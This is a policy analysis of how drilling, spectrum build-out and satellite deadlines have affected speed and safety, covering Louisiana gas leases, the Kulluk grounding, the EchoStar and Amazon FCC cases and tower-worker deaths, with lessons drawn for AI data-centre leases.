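In the last quarter before expiry, companies started about 61 more wells than the curve predicts, roughly three times the expected number. They started about 13 extra wells in the quarter before that, and there was no clear excess after the deadline. A second, smaller peak came two years later, with about 14 and 22 extra wells in the last two quarters of the extension period. Where the first lease to expire had an extension clause, the first peak was smaller and the second one larger. So companies that could buy an extension often did, and many of them then waited until the end of it to drill.

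The peak remains in comparisons of wells within the same calendar quarter, so it doesn't seem to come from many leases happening to expire when gas prices were high. Together, the four quarters before the two deadlines contain about 109 extra wells, in a sample where companies drilled 712 units. The full effect of the deadline may be larger, because companies may also bring wells forward by a year or more, which would not show up as a peak.

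Many of these wells seem to have served mainly to hold land. Of the units with any drilling, 74 percent had only one well, and many still had only one in March 2017. Herrnstadt and colleagues also estimated the profit on the first well in 73 units. The average profit was $1.18 million when no leases were about to expire. When leases on more than a tenth of the unit's land were about to expire, the average fell to $0.24 million, and 37 percent of the wells lost money. Ordinary commercial pressure would not have led a company to drill a losing well at that moment, so the deadline clearly added to the pressure to drill.

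It added less than the landowners may have hoped, because one well satisfied the clause for the whole unit. Large landowners in other states have responded with clauses that limit how much land a single well can hold. In Louisiana, owners argued in court for a similar limit and lost to the state's regulators. A data-centre lease that requires only that construction start would have the same weakness.

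### Why a deadline can create value

Herrnstadt and colleagues show that the deadline can leave the company and the landowner better off in total, even when it leads the company to drill a well at a loss. The company pays the whole cost of a well but gives the landowner part of the revenue as a royalty, so it turns down some wells that would be worth drilling for the two parties together.

Suppose a well costs $10 million and would bring in $12 million. Without a royalty, the company makes $2 million. With a 25 percent royalty, it keeps only $9 million of the revenue and loses $1 million, so it waits until the expected revenue exceeds about $13.3 million. A deadline can lead the company to drill now if keeping the lease is worth more than the $1 million loss. The company and the lessor then gain a combined $2 million without having to wait. But if the expected revenue were only $8 million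 and the lease were valuable enough, the same deadline could lead the company to drill a well that loses them a combined $2 million.

To find out which effect is larger, the researchers built a model in which a company decides each quarter whether to drill, given uncertain gas prices and drilling costs. The company also chooses how much water to use in fracking, which strongly affects how much gas the well produces. They fitted the model to the Louisiana data and simulated four leases for a unit of average quality. Total surplus in the table is the project's combined value to the company and the landowner, after tax.

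| Lease | Chance of a first well within five years | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No royalty, no deadline | 30% | $2.60m |
| 25% royalty, no deadline | 8% | $1.71m |
| No royalty, five-year deadline | 90% | $2.14m |
| 25% royalty, five-year deadline | 25% | $1.76m |

Without a royalty, the deadline does harm because it causes too much early drilling. Combined with a royalty, it brings the chance of drilling back close to the best level and raises surplus slightly. Averaged over units of all qualities, it recovers only 7.3 percent of the value lost to the royalty.

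The gain is small because the deadline speeds up only the first well, and the royalty still leads companies to use less water and get less gas from each well. Companies also bunch their drilling at the deadline instead of drilling when prices are best. The deadline recovers 42.6 percent of the loss in a version of the model closer to traditional gas drilling, with room for only one well per unit and no choice about how much water to use.

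The model does not fully explain why landowners insist on primary terms. In the main version, a five-year term slightly lowers the owner's expected revenue, from $2.39 million to $2.31 million, partly because fewer companies accept the lease. Owners may dislike having their land tied up. When the researchers added a cost of $100,000 for each year under contract to the simpler version of the model, a five-year term raised the owner's value by 6.6 percent instead of 0.7 percent. They also note that lease terms vary little between places and over time, which suggests habit may play a part.

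This defence of deadlines applies to data centres only if the deal gives the developer a reason to wait too long, as paying the government a share of revenue would. A fixed rent would not create that reason, because the developer would keep everything it earned above the rent, although a government might still want the site open sooner for other reasons.

The study does not measure accidents, injuries or spills, and its measure of total surplus leaves out harm to workers and neighbours. Its closest check on safety found that wells drilled just before expiry were complete and producing, and that their output, water use and reported cost were not unusually low. This is some evidence against shoddy work on a large scale. However, the average well cost about $10 million, so a skipped inspection or an overtired crew would hardly affect the reported cost.

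### Slower permits and fewer spills in Wyoming

*Sooner or Safer?*, a working paper on Wyoming by Edwards, O'Grady and Jenkins (2019), does have data on spills. When Congress subsidised the first transcontinental railroad in the 1860s, it gave the railroad every other square mile of land along the route and kept most of the rest. This left a checkerboard of private and federal land above gas fields that nobody had yet discovered. The paper uses the checkerboard as a natural experiment, because the two kinds of land should have much the same geology.

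All drillers in Wyoming need a state permit. On federal land they also need one from the Bureau of Land Management, which involves an environmental review and a site visit. In the 2000s, 23 percent of planned wells on private land and 58 percent of those on federal land had not been drilled a year after companies received the state permit. Companies drilled about 25 wells a year per thousand square miles of private land, compared with 11 on federal land.

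Spills were less common on federal land. In an average year between 1992 and 2015, companies reported at least one spill on 2.70 percent of the producing sections (square-mile plots) that originally went to the railroad, and on 1.27 percent of those the government originally kept. Some land has changed hands since, so the researchers used the original pattern to predict who owns each section now. After they adjusted for the amount of oil and gas produced, the year and the local area, the chance of a spill was still about 1.4 percentage points lower on federal land.

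The gap might have arisen because careful companies chose federal land and careless ones avoided it. Edwards and colleagues tested this by comparing sections operated by the same company, and the gap was still 1.1 to 1.3 points. The same company apparently behaved differently, or at least had fewer spills, under the stricter regime. Edwards and colleagues also estimated that each avoided spill cost about $192,000 in lost profit, assuming a well costs about $5 million.

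Edwards and colleagues conclude that the delay itself does not seem to prevent spills. Among wells permitted between 1987 and 2002, the share that companies had not drilled within a year was 13 percentage points higher on federal land. For 2003 to 2010 it was 35 points higher, yet the gap in spill rates stayed roughly the same. The federal bureau also sets detailed construction requirements, inspects wells and fines companies that break the rules, and any of these could explain the lower spill rate on federal land.

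The paper also mentions, but does not test, a difference in lease deadlines. Private leases typically last three to five years, while nearly all federal leases in Wyoming last ten. The private land therefore had both the shorter deadlines and the higher spill rate, as one would expect if deadlines led to careless work. But it was also inspected less, and the data cannot separate the two effects. A better test would compare spills and injuries at wells under the same regulator, some drilled just before a lease expired and others drilled with years to spare.

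The spill records have limits too. Most reports leave out the size of the spill, so a leak of two barrels counts as much as one of two thousand. Companies may also have moved some of their riskier equipment, such as storage tanks, from federal to private land, which would exaggerate the difference. And a spill can happen decades after the drilling crew has left, so the records are a poor guide to what a rushed crew did.

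The Wyoming result is mildly reassuring for AI deals. If the federal rules and inspections prevented the spills, a government could try to shorten developers' wait for data-centre permits without weakening similar checks, as long as the faster process kept the site visits and detailed requirements.

### The grounding of the *Kulluk*

Investigators looked directly at whether a date influenced a dangerous decision in the case of the *Kulluk*, a drilling unit that Shell owned for work in the Arctic. On December 21, 2012, the ship *Aiviq* left Dutch Harbor, Alaska, towing the *Kulluk* toward the Seattle area for maintenance and repairs. The rig broke away in a severe storm, and repeated attempts to hold it on a line failed. It ran aground off Kodiak Island on the evening of December 31. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Marine Accident Brief* records four minor injuries among the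 *Aiviq*'s crew.

The date came from tax law. Shell believed it would owe Alaska's tax on oil and gas property if the rig was still in state waters on January 1, 2013. Before the accident, a Shell spokesman told a reporter that the tax had "influenced the timing of our departure", according to the Anchorage Daily News (2014). Afterwards, he and a Shell executive, Sean Churchfield, denied that the tax was the reason the ships left when they did. Churchfield later admitted under oath to Coast Guard investigators that it had been a factor, and the Coast Guard concluded that the tax laws had influenced the decision to make the tow.

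In the shortcut inequality from the previous section, the tax was a cliff penalty and the shortcut was crossing the Gulf of Alaska in midwinter instead of waiting for better weather. Shell gained nothing, because the rig ran aground in Alaska about three hours before the new year.

How much the tax date mattered depends on what the main mistake was, and press accounts of the Coast Guard report differ on this. Offshore Energy's *Shell's attempt to avoid tax in Alaska partly led to Kulluk grounding* reports that the most significant factor was the decision to attempt the voyage in winter, which the tax influenced. Maritime Professional's *USCG Releases Kulluk Grounding Investigation Report* (2014) reports that it was poor assessment and management of the risks of a complex winter tow. On that reading, a company with the same tax deadline could have planned the tow properly, or seen that it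 was too dangerous and paid the tax. The transport safety board's finding is closer to the second account, since it named Shell's inadequate risk assessment as the probable cause.

The planning failures went beyond the choice of date. Offshore Energy reports that Shell and its marine contractor, Edison Chouest Offshore, managed the risks badly and did not take effective towing measures. The storm was violent, but the Associated Press's *Poor management led to Shell grounding* describes it as fairly routine for an Alaskan winter, so a competent plan would have allowed for such a storm.

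The short Arctic season probably added pressure too. Sea ice limits offshore drilling there to a few months in summer and autumn, so a company that wants a rig ready for the next season has to move it to the shipyard, repair it and bring it back in the months between. Shell would therefore have had some reason to move the *Kulluk* that winter even without the tax. It might still have left that week, or waited for a better forecast.

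The *Kulluk* case is good evidence that a date with sudden financial consequences can affect a safety decision at a large, experienced company. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody investigates the voyages that leave in a hurry and arrive safely. Alaska didn't set its tax date to hurry anyone, and data centre developers may face similar unintended deadlines, such as the September 2028 cut-off for federal loans. A government could overlook these even if it sets only lenient deadlines in its leases.

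### Suspensions that stop the clock

The government can suspend a federal oil and gas lease, which could have helped in a case like this if the deadline had been in the lease. A suspension pauses the primary term, so a company that runs into trouble doesn't have to choose between drilling in bad conditions and losing its lease.

For offshore leases, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *When may the Regional Supervisor grant an SOO?* (2016) allows a suspension of operations when unexpected weather, unavoidable accidents, delays in getting a rig or other events outside the company's control prevent it from drilling. The company must apply before the lease runs out, explain why it needs the time and submit a reasonable schedule of work. The regulator can also require a study and use the results to decide whether to lift the suspension and what the company must do to protect life,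 property and the environment.

Another section, *Effect of suspensions on lease term*, allows suspensions of up to five years each, including several in a row. A suspension normally extends the lease by the same length of time, but not if the regulator ordered it because of gross negligence or a wilful violation. This denies extra time to a company whose own recklessness caused the delay. It could also give a company another reason to hide a violation, especially near the end of its lease.

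The rules are less helpful to a company that wants a month to fix an ordinary mistake in its own work, such as a badly fitted valve, because this is neither unexpected weather nor an unavoidable accident. Order 14141 left a similar doubt about data-centre developers that were still fixing their security. Yet a government that cares about safety should want to allow this kind of delay most, since a developer can easily avoid it by keeping quiet about the problem.

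On land, the Bureau of Land Management grants lease suspensions for permit problems and environmental reviews, among other reasons, and some have lasted for decades. Petroleum News also lists weather and economic conditions as reasons, and notes that rent stops during a suspension as well. *Oil and Gas Lease Management* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that a small portion of federal onshore leases were suspended at the end of the 2016 fiscal year. This count on a single date does not show how many companies asked for a suspension or how many the bureau refused. The bureau did not require its staff to record the reasons for suspensions in its database, so the auditors had difficulty finding them out and could not easily tell how many suspensions were related to safety.

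Granting suspensions too easily defeats the purpose of a drilling deadline. The Wilderness Society, which campaigns to protect public land, argues that the bureau grants them routinely, often for questionable reasons, leaving millions of acres in limbo. GAO found that the bureau did not monitor suspensions consistently. The bureau's later guidance, *Monitoring and Review of Lease Suspensions*, responds to GAO's advice that it record its reasons and check whether each suspension is still necessary. A government that wrote a similar clause into data-centre leases could keep those records from the start, and would then know whether developers were using the extra time to fix safety problems or to wait for a better market.

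## Build-out deadlines for spectrum licences

Two radio transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place can interfere with each other, so governments often license a frequency to a single user in each area. If that user builds nothing, the frequency may go unused. A company might leave a licence idle, which regulators call warehousing, because it is waiting for cheaper equipment, hopes to sell the licence at a higher price or wants to keep a rival out.

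The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial spectrum in the United States, uses build-out requirements to try to stop companies from holding spectrum without using it. A licence holder's network must reach a stated level of coverage or use by a set date, or the holder typically loses all or part of the licence. The written penalty is about as strict as the drill-or-lose clause in an oil and gas lease, but the FCC has often postponed the date. The big disputes have been about whether companies built enough, not whether they built too fast.

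### What counts as built

GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2014) reviews these requirements. The FCC sets a different test for each type of licence:

- Population. The holder of one kind of mobile-phone licence must offer service to a third of the people in its area within five years and two-thirds within ten.
- Area. A nationwide holder in the 220 MHz band can qualify by covering 750,000 square kilometres within five years and twice that within ten.
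- Operation. A company with a private radio system for its own staff must have it working within 12 months.
- "Substantial service". This is a description in words, with no fixed number. The FCC sometimes gives examples of what would pass, such as building a certain number of links.

A company can often pass a population test by covering the cities and ignoring the countryside. The substantial-service test leaves room for new technology, but it is hard to apply. GAO found 19 claims of substantial service that had been waiting at least four years for an FCC decision.

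The FCC relies on licence holders to certify that they have met the requirement. If a holder sends no certification, the FCC's system automatically puts the licence on a public list 30 days after the deadline and cancels it 30 days later. Holders who won their licences at auction must attach evidence such as coverage maps, which FCC staff review. For other licences, the system accepts the certification automatically. The FCC does not send teams to check how much a company has built.

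### What happened to 26,217 licences

GAO chose five of about 45 wireless services for variety and tracked licences with deadlines through 2012. Holders met the build-out requirement for 75 percent of the licences. They asked for more time on 9 percent, and the FCC granted 74 percent of those requests.

| Service | Licences | Requirement met | Terminated for missing it | Holder sought an extension | Requests granted |
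|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones (broadband PCS) | 3,558 | 88% | 2% | 5% | 42% |
| Paging and two-way radio (220 MHz) | 963 | 19% | 55% | 50% | 54% |
| High-frequency fixed links (39 GHz) | 1,672 | 50% | 29% | 100% | 83% |
| Fixed microwave links | 10,478 | 60% | 21% | Under 1% | 61% |
| Private company radio | 9,546 | 96% | 3% | Under 1% | 96% |
| All five | 26,217 | 75% | 14% | 9% | 74% |

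In most of the remaining cases, the licence ended before its deadline, or the holder lost some frequencies and kept others. The averages don't show how much outcomes differed between companies and bands. One company held 1,955 of the 2,179 microwave licences that the FCC terminated. In the 220 MHz and 39 GHz bands, the main obstacle was that manufacturers did not yet sell suitable equipment, and the FCC gave all 220 MHz holders a three-year extension of their first deadline.

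The high overall success rate doesn't show that the deadlines sped up the work. GAO didn't compare these licences with similar ones that had no deadline, or measure whether building bunched just before the deadline, as drilling did in Louisiana. One microwave company told GAO that it usually finishes building within two to four months, so an 18-month limit made no difference. Licence holders and experts generally doubted that warehousing was a major problem, and one holder said consumer demand gave it no reason to leave spectrum idle.

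There is some evidence that a firm deadline makes a difference in borderline cases. The FCC turned down extension requests for 107 mobile-phone licences, and the holders still met the build-out requirement for 43 of them. Either they had not needed the extra time, or the refusal led them to find a way to manage without it. Holders who were granted extensions did better, meeting the requirement for 63 of 75 licences, but they may have had problems that were easier to solve.

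GAO also interviewed ten licence holders, nine industry associations and nine policy experts. All ten holders and six of the associations supported build-out requirements, while most of the experts were ambivalent or opposed. Many interviewees thought extensions were useful when something unexpected went wrong, such as interference from another user. One expert said the FCC had granted so many extensions that companies no longer expected it to enforce the rule. Another found the individual extensions reasonable but thought they could undermine the rule's purpose. Some in the industry complained instead that the FCC had become less willing to grant extensions and that they could not predict which requests would succeed.

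The interviews and the five services do not support conclusions about spectrum licences in general. GAO also did not look at injuries to the crews who climb the towers, so its study provides little evidence about whether build-out deadlines are safe.

### What holders do when the date is near

A company that is running out of time can try to finish, ask for an extension, sell the licence to someone who will use it, or build only the minimum that counts. The FCC's rules for keeping a licence in use set a low minimum. Once a mobile network's deadline has passed, the holder can lose the licence if it stops providing service for 180 days in a row, but serving one unaffiliated customer is enough to prevent this.

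GAO's interviews contain hints that some licence holders build only what the deadlines require. Two holders wanted the FCC to tell them early whether their plans would qualify, so that they would not have to add equipment just to save a licence. Two holders and three experts said the deadlines could push companies toward older technology because it is quicker to install. Some interviewees wanted the FCC to make random checks. GAO did not test whether the networks that holders said they had built actually worked, so its figure of 75 percent depends partly on honest reporting.

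### EchoStar's 5G network

The biggest dispute over minimal building concerns EchoStar, the parent of the satellite-television company DISH. In 2019, when the mobile operators T-Mobile and Sprint were merging, DISH bought Sprint's Boost Mobile brand and promised to build a new nationwide 5G network. In return, the FCC gave it more time on several licences. One of the new terms required DISH to offer 5G service to at least 70 percent of the population in its licence areas by June 14, 2025, according to TV Tech's *FCC Opens Review of EchoStar's 5G, Satellite Spectrum*.

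FCC staff extended that deadline in September 2024, nine months ahead of time. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Reviews EchoStar's 2 GHz Spectrum Rights* (2025) reports that EchoStar got until June 14, 2028 in exchange for a series of commitments, including one to cover more of certain large markets by the end of 2024. EchoStar then filed declarations that it had met that commitment.

ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, checked some of these declarations and found reasons to doubt them. Around Pittsburgh, EchoStar claimed to cover about 82 percent of the population, just above the required 80 percent. ICLE calculated only 67 percent from coverage data that EchoStar filed with the FCC for another purpose. The gap seems to come mainly from EchoStar using different standards. For the licence, it counted places where a phone could send 56 kilobits per second, about the speed of an old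 dial-up modem, while its other filings used 320 kilobits per second for voice calls. EchoStar also used maps of its 600 MHz signal, which travels unusually far, to show coverage for licences in other bands.

ICLE's figures for Harrisburg suggest that the commitment itself may have required almost no new coverage. EchoStar had already met the new target there by June 2024, before it asked for the extension. By the December deadline, it had added coverage for only 738 people.

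EchoStar's chairman, Charlie Ergen, said the company had met or exceeded every commitment, with 24,000 sites offering service to more than 268 million people. New America's Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge (2025), two advocacy groups, defended the extension as good for competition and consumers. SpaceX, which wanted one of EchoStar's bands for itself, told the FCC that EchoStar was using that band at less than 5 percent of the level one would expect from a real network.

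In May 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr ordered a review of EchoStar's compliance and warned that it could lose its licences. A commentator in the Yale Journal on Regulation objected that Carr's letter gave no meaningful statistics to support the charge that EchoStar was holding spectrum without using it. Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar Fulfilled Last Commitment in Deadline Extension Deal, Company Says* reports that EchoStar then missed interest payments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and blamed the uncertainty over its licences. By September, EchoStar had agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion.

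On the day EchoStar announced the SpaceX sale, Carr told his staff to find that the company had met its obligations, according to Communications Daily's *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals* (2025). As a result, the FCC never published a finding on whether the coverage claims were sound. The analyst Blair Levin thought the FCC had wanted to force a sale. ICLE's evidence shows how a company could pass a coverage test cheaply but does not prove that EchoStar broke its promise.

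EchoStar's subsidiary DISH Wireless and its affiliates spent more than $13 billion on the network between 2020 and 2025, according to the FCC's July 2026 order *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026). The sales meant dismantling the network's radio equipment. DISH Wireless told thousands of suppliers that it no longer had to honour their contracts, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 2026. The FCC made EchoStar put $2.4 billion into a fund for companies that had worked on the network. The public got little lasting benefit from the rush to extend coverage, though nobody can say how much EchoStar would have built without the licence conditions, since it also wanted to become a mobile operator.

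The sales also weakened the threat behind the deadlines, because a company that expects to be able to sell an undeveloped licence for billions has less reason to fear missing them. T-Mobile asked the FCC to cancel the 600 MHz licences that EchoStar had not built on, to "prevent unjust enrichment". The FCC refused when it approved the AT&T sale in May 2026. Its rules allow the sale of such licences even if the holder has built nothing, and it gave AT&T new deadlines, though stricter ones than AT&T had proposed.

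AT&T began using another of the bands, at 3.45 GHz, at 23,000 sites within weeks of getting temporary permission, according to Fierce Network's *FCC gives conditional OK to EchoStar's spectrum sales to AT&T, SpaceX*. EchoStar had left those frequencies unused. AT&T already had the towers and customers, which probably mattered more than any licence deadline.

VTel, a small Vermont operator, challenged the 2024 extension, arguing that it changed the terms after an auction in which VTel had also bid. In *Monitoring DISH's Compliance with Conditions Granting an Extension of Time* (2026), the FCC dismissed the challenge because VTel could not show a direct injury. Losing bidders for data-centre land could have a similar grievance if the winner promised a fast schedule and then got more time.

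### Amazon's satellites

Amazon's satellite target is easier to check than a phone coverage target. In July 2020, the FCC authorised Amazon to launch a constellation of internet satellites, later set at 3,232. Amazon had to have half of them, 1,616, working by July 30, 2026 and all by July 30, 2029. If it missed the halfway date, the rules would cap the constellation at the number already in orbit, and Amazon would forfeit a bond.

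In January 2026, with 180 satellites launched, Amazon asked for two more years or a waiver. It blamed a shortage of rockets, bad weather, technical problems and government launches that took priority over its own. Early delays had also held up the prototypes it needed to finish the design and start mass production. Amazon said it had invested more than $10 billion and paid millions above the contract price to speed up launches. The extra payments show that Amazon was hurrying, but it was also trying to catch up with SpaceX, so they do not show how much of the hurry was due to the deadline.

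The FCC granted a waiver on June 5, 2026, in *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026). It reasoned that SpaceX was the only company selling broadband from low orbit to American consumers, and that capping Amazon's constellation would deprive them of a second choice. The FCC still imposed some costs:

- Amazon would forfeit its bond if it missed the July date.
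- Satellites that were not working by then would temporarily lose their priority over newer systems in the sharing of frequencies. They would regain it in March 2028, or sooner if Amazon reached the halfway mark.
- Amazon could bring that date forward by five months by certifying that it had built enough satellites and bought enough launches to reach the halfway mark. The FCC reserved the right to inspect the evidence.

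SpaceX had argued for putting the late satellites in a later priority group, and the FCC said its temporary demotion met that objection.

The FCC waived the halfway milestone but kept the final deadline, which may create more time pressure later unless Amazon expects another waiver. Amazon had 331 satellites in orbit in early June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Amazon Leo Deadline Waiver* (2026). It would need to add about 77 a month to finish by July 2029, compared with about 35 a month since its January request. If it had met the halfway target, it would have needed only 45 a month after that.

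The case also shows why a harsh penalty may not be believable. The FCC wanted a working network, and enforcing the cap would have left it with a smaller one. A government that wants AI data centres as soon as possible would face the same problem with a developer that was late but had finished most of a building, because evicting it would usually delay the site further. A developer that understands this will treat the deadline in its lease as negotiable.

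### How extensions change the reward for a shortcut

A negotiable deadline gives developers less reason to take risks. In the earlier worked example, a $200 million cliff penalty made skipping a test worth $60 million, against an expected cost of $20 million. If the developer believes it has a 74 percent chance of getting a free extension when it runs late, its expected loss from lateness falls to $52 million and the gain from skipping the test falls to $15.6 million. Running the test is then the better choice, as it is in this example whenever the chance of an extension is above two in three.

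The FCC's approval rate is only a rough guide to that chance. Officials told GAO that companies usually sound out the staff first and apply only if approval is likely. The calculation also leaves out lost revenue, which alone can make the shortcut worthwhile.

One licence holder told GAO that slow answers to extension requests can lead a company to speed up construction and spend extra money in case the FCC refuses. An extension granted the week before the deadline may come too late to prevent the night shifts. EchoStar's experience also shows that new officials may reopen an extension granted by their predecessors, which leaves a company with little spare time when it has a lot to lose.

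The spectrum cases mostly show delay and disputed coverage, with little sign of unsafe haste. Making deadlines stricter to fix these problems could bring back the pressure to cut corners.

### Testing for full-capacity operation

Order 14141 set full-capacity operation as its target for data centres, which is harder to fake than a start of construction. A developer could still meet such a target in name only. It could lower the official design load from, say, 1,000 megawatts to 600, fill the halls with old chips, or run every computer on pointless calculations for an afternoon and then switch half of them off. If the lease let the developer certify its own compliance, the government might not find out.

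A lease could prevent most of this by fixing the design load at signing and requiring several weeks of electricity-meter records. The FCC took a similar approach in *Applications of Spectrum Business Trust 2025-1, Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), which approved SpaceX's purchase from EchoStar. The order replaced the old coverage rules with targets for signal quality, upload speed and efficient use of the spectrum. SpaceX must agree a measurement plan with the FCC at least nine months before the first milestone, and then supply data on the service customers receive.

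Its penalties are a less suitable model for a building site. If SpaceX misses the first set of targets for a licence, its final deadline for that licence comes a year earlier, and missing the second set brings it forward by two more years. Under the same rule, a data-centre developer that fell behind would have less time to finish.

Even with accurate meter records, a developer could reach full load before engineers had finished checking the backup power, cooling and security systems, because a meter records only how much power the site is using. A developer could also finish a safe building on time and still fail the test because its main customer had not moved in. A better test for safety would count a hall as complete once it could run at its design load and had passed its safety and security checks, even if no customer was using it yet.

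## Deaths of tower workers during network build-outs

American mobile-phone carriers, which hold the spectrum licences, rarely employ the people who climb their towers. They hire contractors to install and replace antennas, and the contractors often subcontract the work to smaller firms. A climber may therefore have to meet a deadline without knowing who set it or why.

Carriers rushed to upgrade their networks in the late 2000s and again in 2013, to keep up with demand and with each other. Between 2017 and 2020, the FCC required nearly a thousand television stations to change channels by a set deadline. Comparing these episodes gives some idea of how commercial pressure and a government deadline each affect tower work.

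### Counting the deaths

ProPublica's *In Race For Better Cell Service, Men Who Climb Towers Pay*, an investigation with the television programme Frontline, found that nearly 100 climbers died on American communication towers between 2003 and 2011. Fifty of them were working on cell sites, and the others on towers for television, radio and other uses. ProPublica estimated that climbers died at more than ten times the rate of construction workers.

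ProPublica calculated that an average of 123.6 tower workers per 100,000 died each year from 2003 to 2010, compared with 10.7 per 100,000 in construction. For every year, it used the 2008 workforce estimate of 8,695 from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency. Twelve tower workers died in 2008, or 138 per 100,000. If firms hired more climbers in busy years, this method overstates the danger in those years. The rise in the rate from 81 in 2005 to 219 in 2006 therefore doesn't prove that each climber faced more risk.

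OSHA's *Telecommunications Towers Small Business Advocacy Review Panel Small Entity Representative Issues Document* (2018) later put the workforce much higher, at about 24,000, while industry sources put it between 10,000 and 30,000. About seven workers a year died from 2016 to 2019, a rate of 29 per 100,000, or 23 to 70 using the industry's range. That is still at least twice the rate in construction, but "ten times" is a rough figure that may no longer hold.

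Sources also disagree on the number of deaths. Wireless Estimator's *US Tower Structure Related Fatalities*, a trade publication's list of individual cases, matches ProPublica's yearly totals from 2005 to 2011. Adding its figures for 2012 and 2013 to ProPublica's gives 108 deaths from 2003 to 2013, while OSHA's *Communication Tower Safety* (2015) gives 91. OSHA searched its own investigations, which leave out the self-employed and accidents only loosely connected to a tower, such as a crane tipping over on bad ground. The trade list includes many of these. Some employers also fail to report accidents, according to OSHA's *Incident Investigations*. The gap is small in most recent years, and in 2014 OSHA's count was higher, at 12 to 10.

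The table uses the trade list throughout, because it covers the whole period.

| Years | Main building work | Deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | AT&T's merger with Cingular, then 3G | 42 | 14 |
| 2009–2012 | Less tower work after the 3G upgrades | 20 | 5 |
| 2013–2014 | 4G upgrades | 24 | 12 |
| 2015–2016 | No single large programme | 11 | 5.5 |
| 2017–2020 | Television channel move, alongside phone work | 29 | 7 |
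| 2021–2024 | 5G | 11 | 3 |

Deaths of tower workers were more than twice as common during the two phone network build-outs as in the years after them. That could be because crews hurried and were careless, or because they made more climbs. The carriers keep their workloads secret, so outsiders can't calculate deaths per job for each year.

### How a carrier's deadline reaches a climber

According to OSHA, a carrier and a climber's employer are often separated by as many as six or seven layers of subcontractors. The top layer is usually a construction-management firm, known in the trade as a turf vendor, which oversees a batch of sites and hires other firms to do the climbing. Those firms may hire others in turn. The Texas Department of Insurance's safety guide *Communications Tower* (2026) still describes sites with several employers and subcontractors as common.

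Each layer of contractors takes a share of the payment. On one AT&T price sheet that ProPublica saw, the turf vendor received $187 for installing a piece of radio equipment and paid its subcontractor $93. The owner of a small Michigan firm further down the chain said he had done the same job for as little as $40. AT&T's contracts also required turf vendors to cut their prices by 5 percent a year. Several subcontractors said they made a profit only by cutting corners, for example by sending three people instead of four, working 18-hour days or climbing in bad weather.

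A carrier can also avoid overseeing safety, and it has a legal reason not to monitor it closely. Thomas Kochan, a management professor at MIT, pointed out that a company that learns of unsafe practices becomes responsible for fixing them. AT&T's contracts included a table of more than 100 tasks, showing whether AT&T wanted to be responsible for each one, give advice on it or just be told about it. In the 2008 contracts that ProPublica examined, AT&T had left the safety entries blank.

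Tower workers can face a tighter deadline than the carrier set. In November 2003, a subcontractor hired Ray Hull to help build a tower in Nebraska for the carrier Nextel, with seven days to finish. When the crane operator left because of the wind, Hull and a colleague drove nonstop to Texas and back for replacement equipment. They found a Nextel truck at the site, assumed the carrier was checking on their progress, and started work without sleeping. The colleague pulled the wrong lever, and Hull fell from 240 feet. He survived but could never climb again. Nextel later argued in court that its final deadline had been a month later, which, if so, means the project had time to spare and the men didn't know it.

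### The death of William Cotton

*Anatomy of a Cell Tower Death* (Knutson and Day, 2012) traces the chain of contractors on a job where William Cotton died on March 10, 2006, at a phone tower in Talladega, Alabama. AT&T, then known as Cingular, was replacing the tower's antennas and had made the job a top priority because of an upcoming NASCAR race. It hired the turf vendor Nsoro, which hired the tower company WesTower, which hired a smaller firm, ALT, to do the climbing. AT&T separately hired Cotton's employer, Betacom, to work on an equipment shelter at the foot of the tower.

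This put one crew directly above another. ALT's foreman told an OSHA inspector that he had felt unsafe working over other people and had asked for a later deadline to avoid it. A project manager working for AT&T testified that he had asked an AT&T manager for more time and that the AT&T manager refused. The AT&T manager testified that he didn't recall the conversation. Around noon, as the Betacom crew left the shelter for lunch, ALT's rope snapped. A 50-pound antenna fell more than 200 feet and killed Cotton.

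The rope was the immediate cause, and ALT should have inspected and replaced it. Betacom had also failed to make sure that its crew wore hard hats. The deadline probably contributed to the death too, because with more time ALT could have lowered the antennas while nobody was below, and the antenna would have fallen on empty ground. But the foreman later told reporters that he had not been worried that day because the Betacom crew was indoors, which is some evidence against the deadline's role.

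OSHA fined ALT $2,000 and Betacom $4,900 and did not investigate the companies above them. AT&T acknowledged setting the deadline but argued that it had not controlled how the contractors worked. It settled with Cotton's family without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge dismissed it from a co-worker's lawsuit. Because AT&T paid no fine, OSHA's penalties gave it little reason to agree to an extension next time.

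### AT&T's network rush

Cotton was the first of 11 workers who died on AT&T jobs from 2006 to 2008. AT&T first had to adjust almost every site in its network after the merger with Cingular. It then had to handle traffic from the iPhone, which went on sale in 2007 and only AT&T carried. One project manager told ProPublica that crews had worked for 40 hours straight. Steve Watts, a risk manager at AT&T until 2007, said he had no doubt that the pressure to build had contributed to deaths. ProPublica's account attributes this pressure to the merger and the iPhone and doesn't mention the build-out requirements in the carriers' licences.

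*Fatal bandwidth* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008) reported that six tower workers died within five weeks in the spring of 2008. Two of them died on AT&T jobs within five days, and AT&T halted construction for safety talks and retraining. Jay Guilford died on another AT&T job three and a half weeks later. He was sliding down a rope when a broken hook came loose. The rules required him to climb down peg by peg, which would have taken longer. But he had already finished his work and seemed to be enjoying himself, so it is hard to say how much the network deadline contributed to his death.

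Fifteen workers died on AT&T jobs between 2003 and 2011, compared with five for T-Mobile, two for Verizon and one for Sprint. The carriers had similar numbers of sites in 2011, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. AT&T had about 2.7 deaths per 10,000 sites, compared with 1.0 for T-Mobile, 0.5 for Verizon and 0.1 for Sprint. Verizon hired its climbing firms directly and, according to subcontractors, paid them more. This difference fits the view that long chains of subcontractors are dangerous, but AT&T also had much more work to do at each site because of the merger.

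Tower work had other safety problems besides haste. OSHA found inadequate training in two dozen of the fatal cases and faulty or misused equipment in almost a third. Ten of the 33 autopsies that ProPublica could obtain showed drugs or alcohol. But inspectors also sometimes identified time pressure, as in the case of a man who fell just before midnight in September 2008 while his crew rushed to meet an accelerated schedule.

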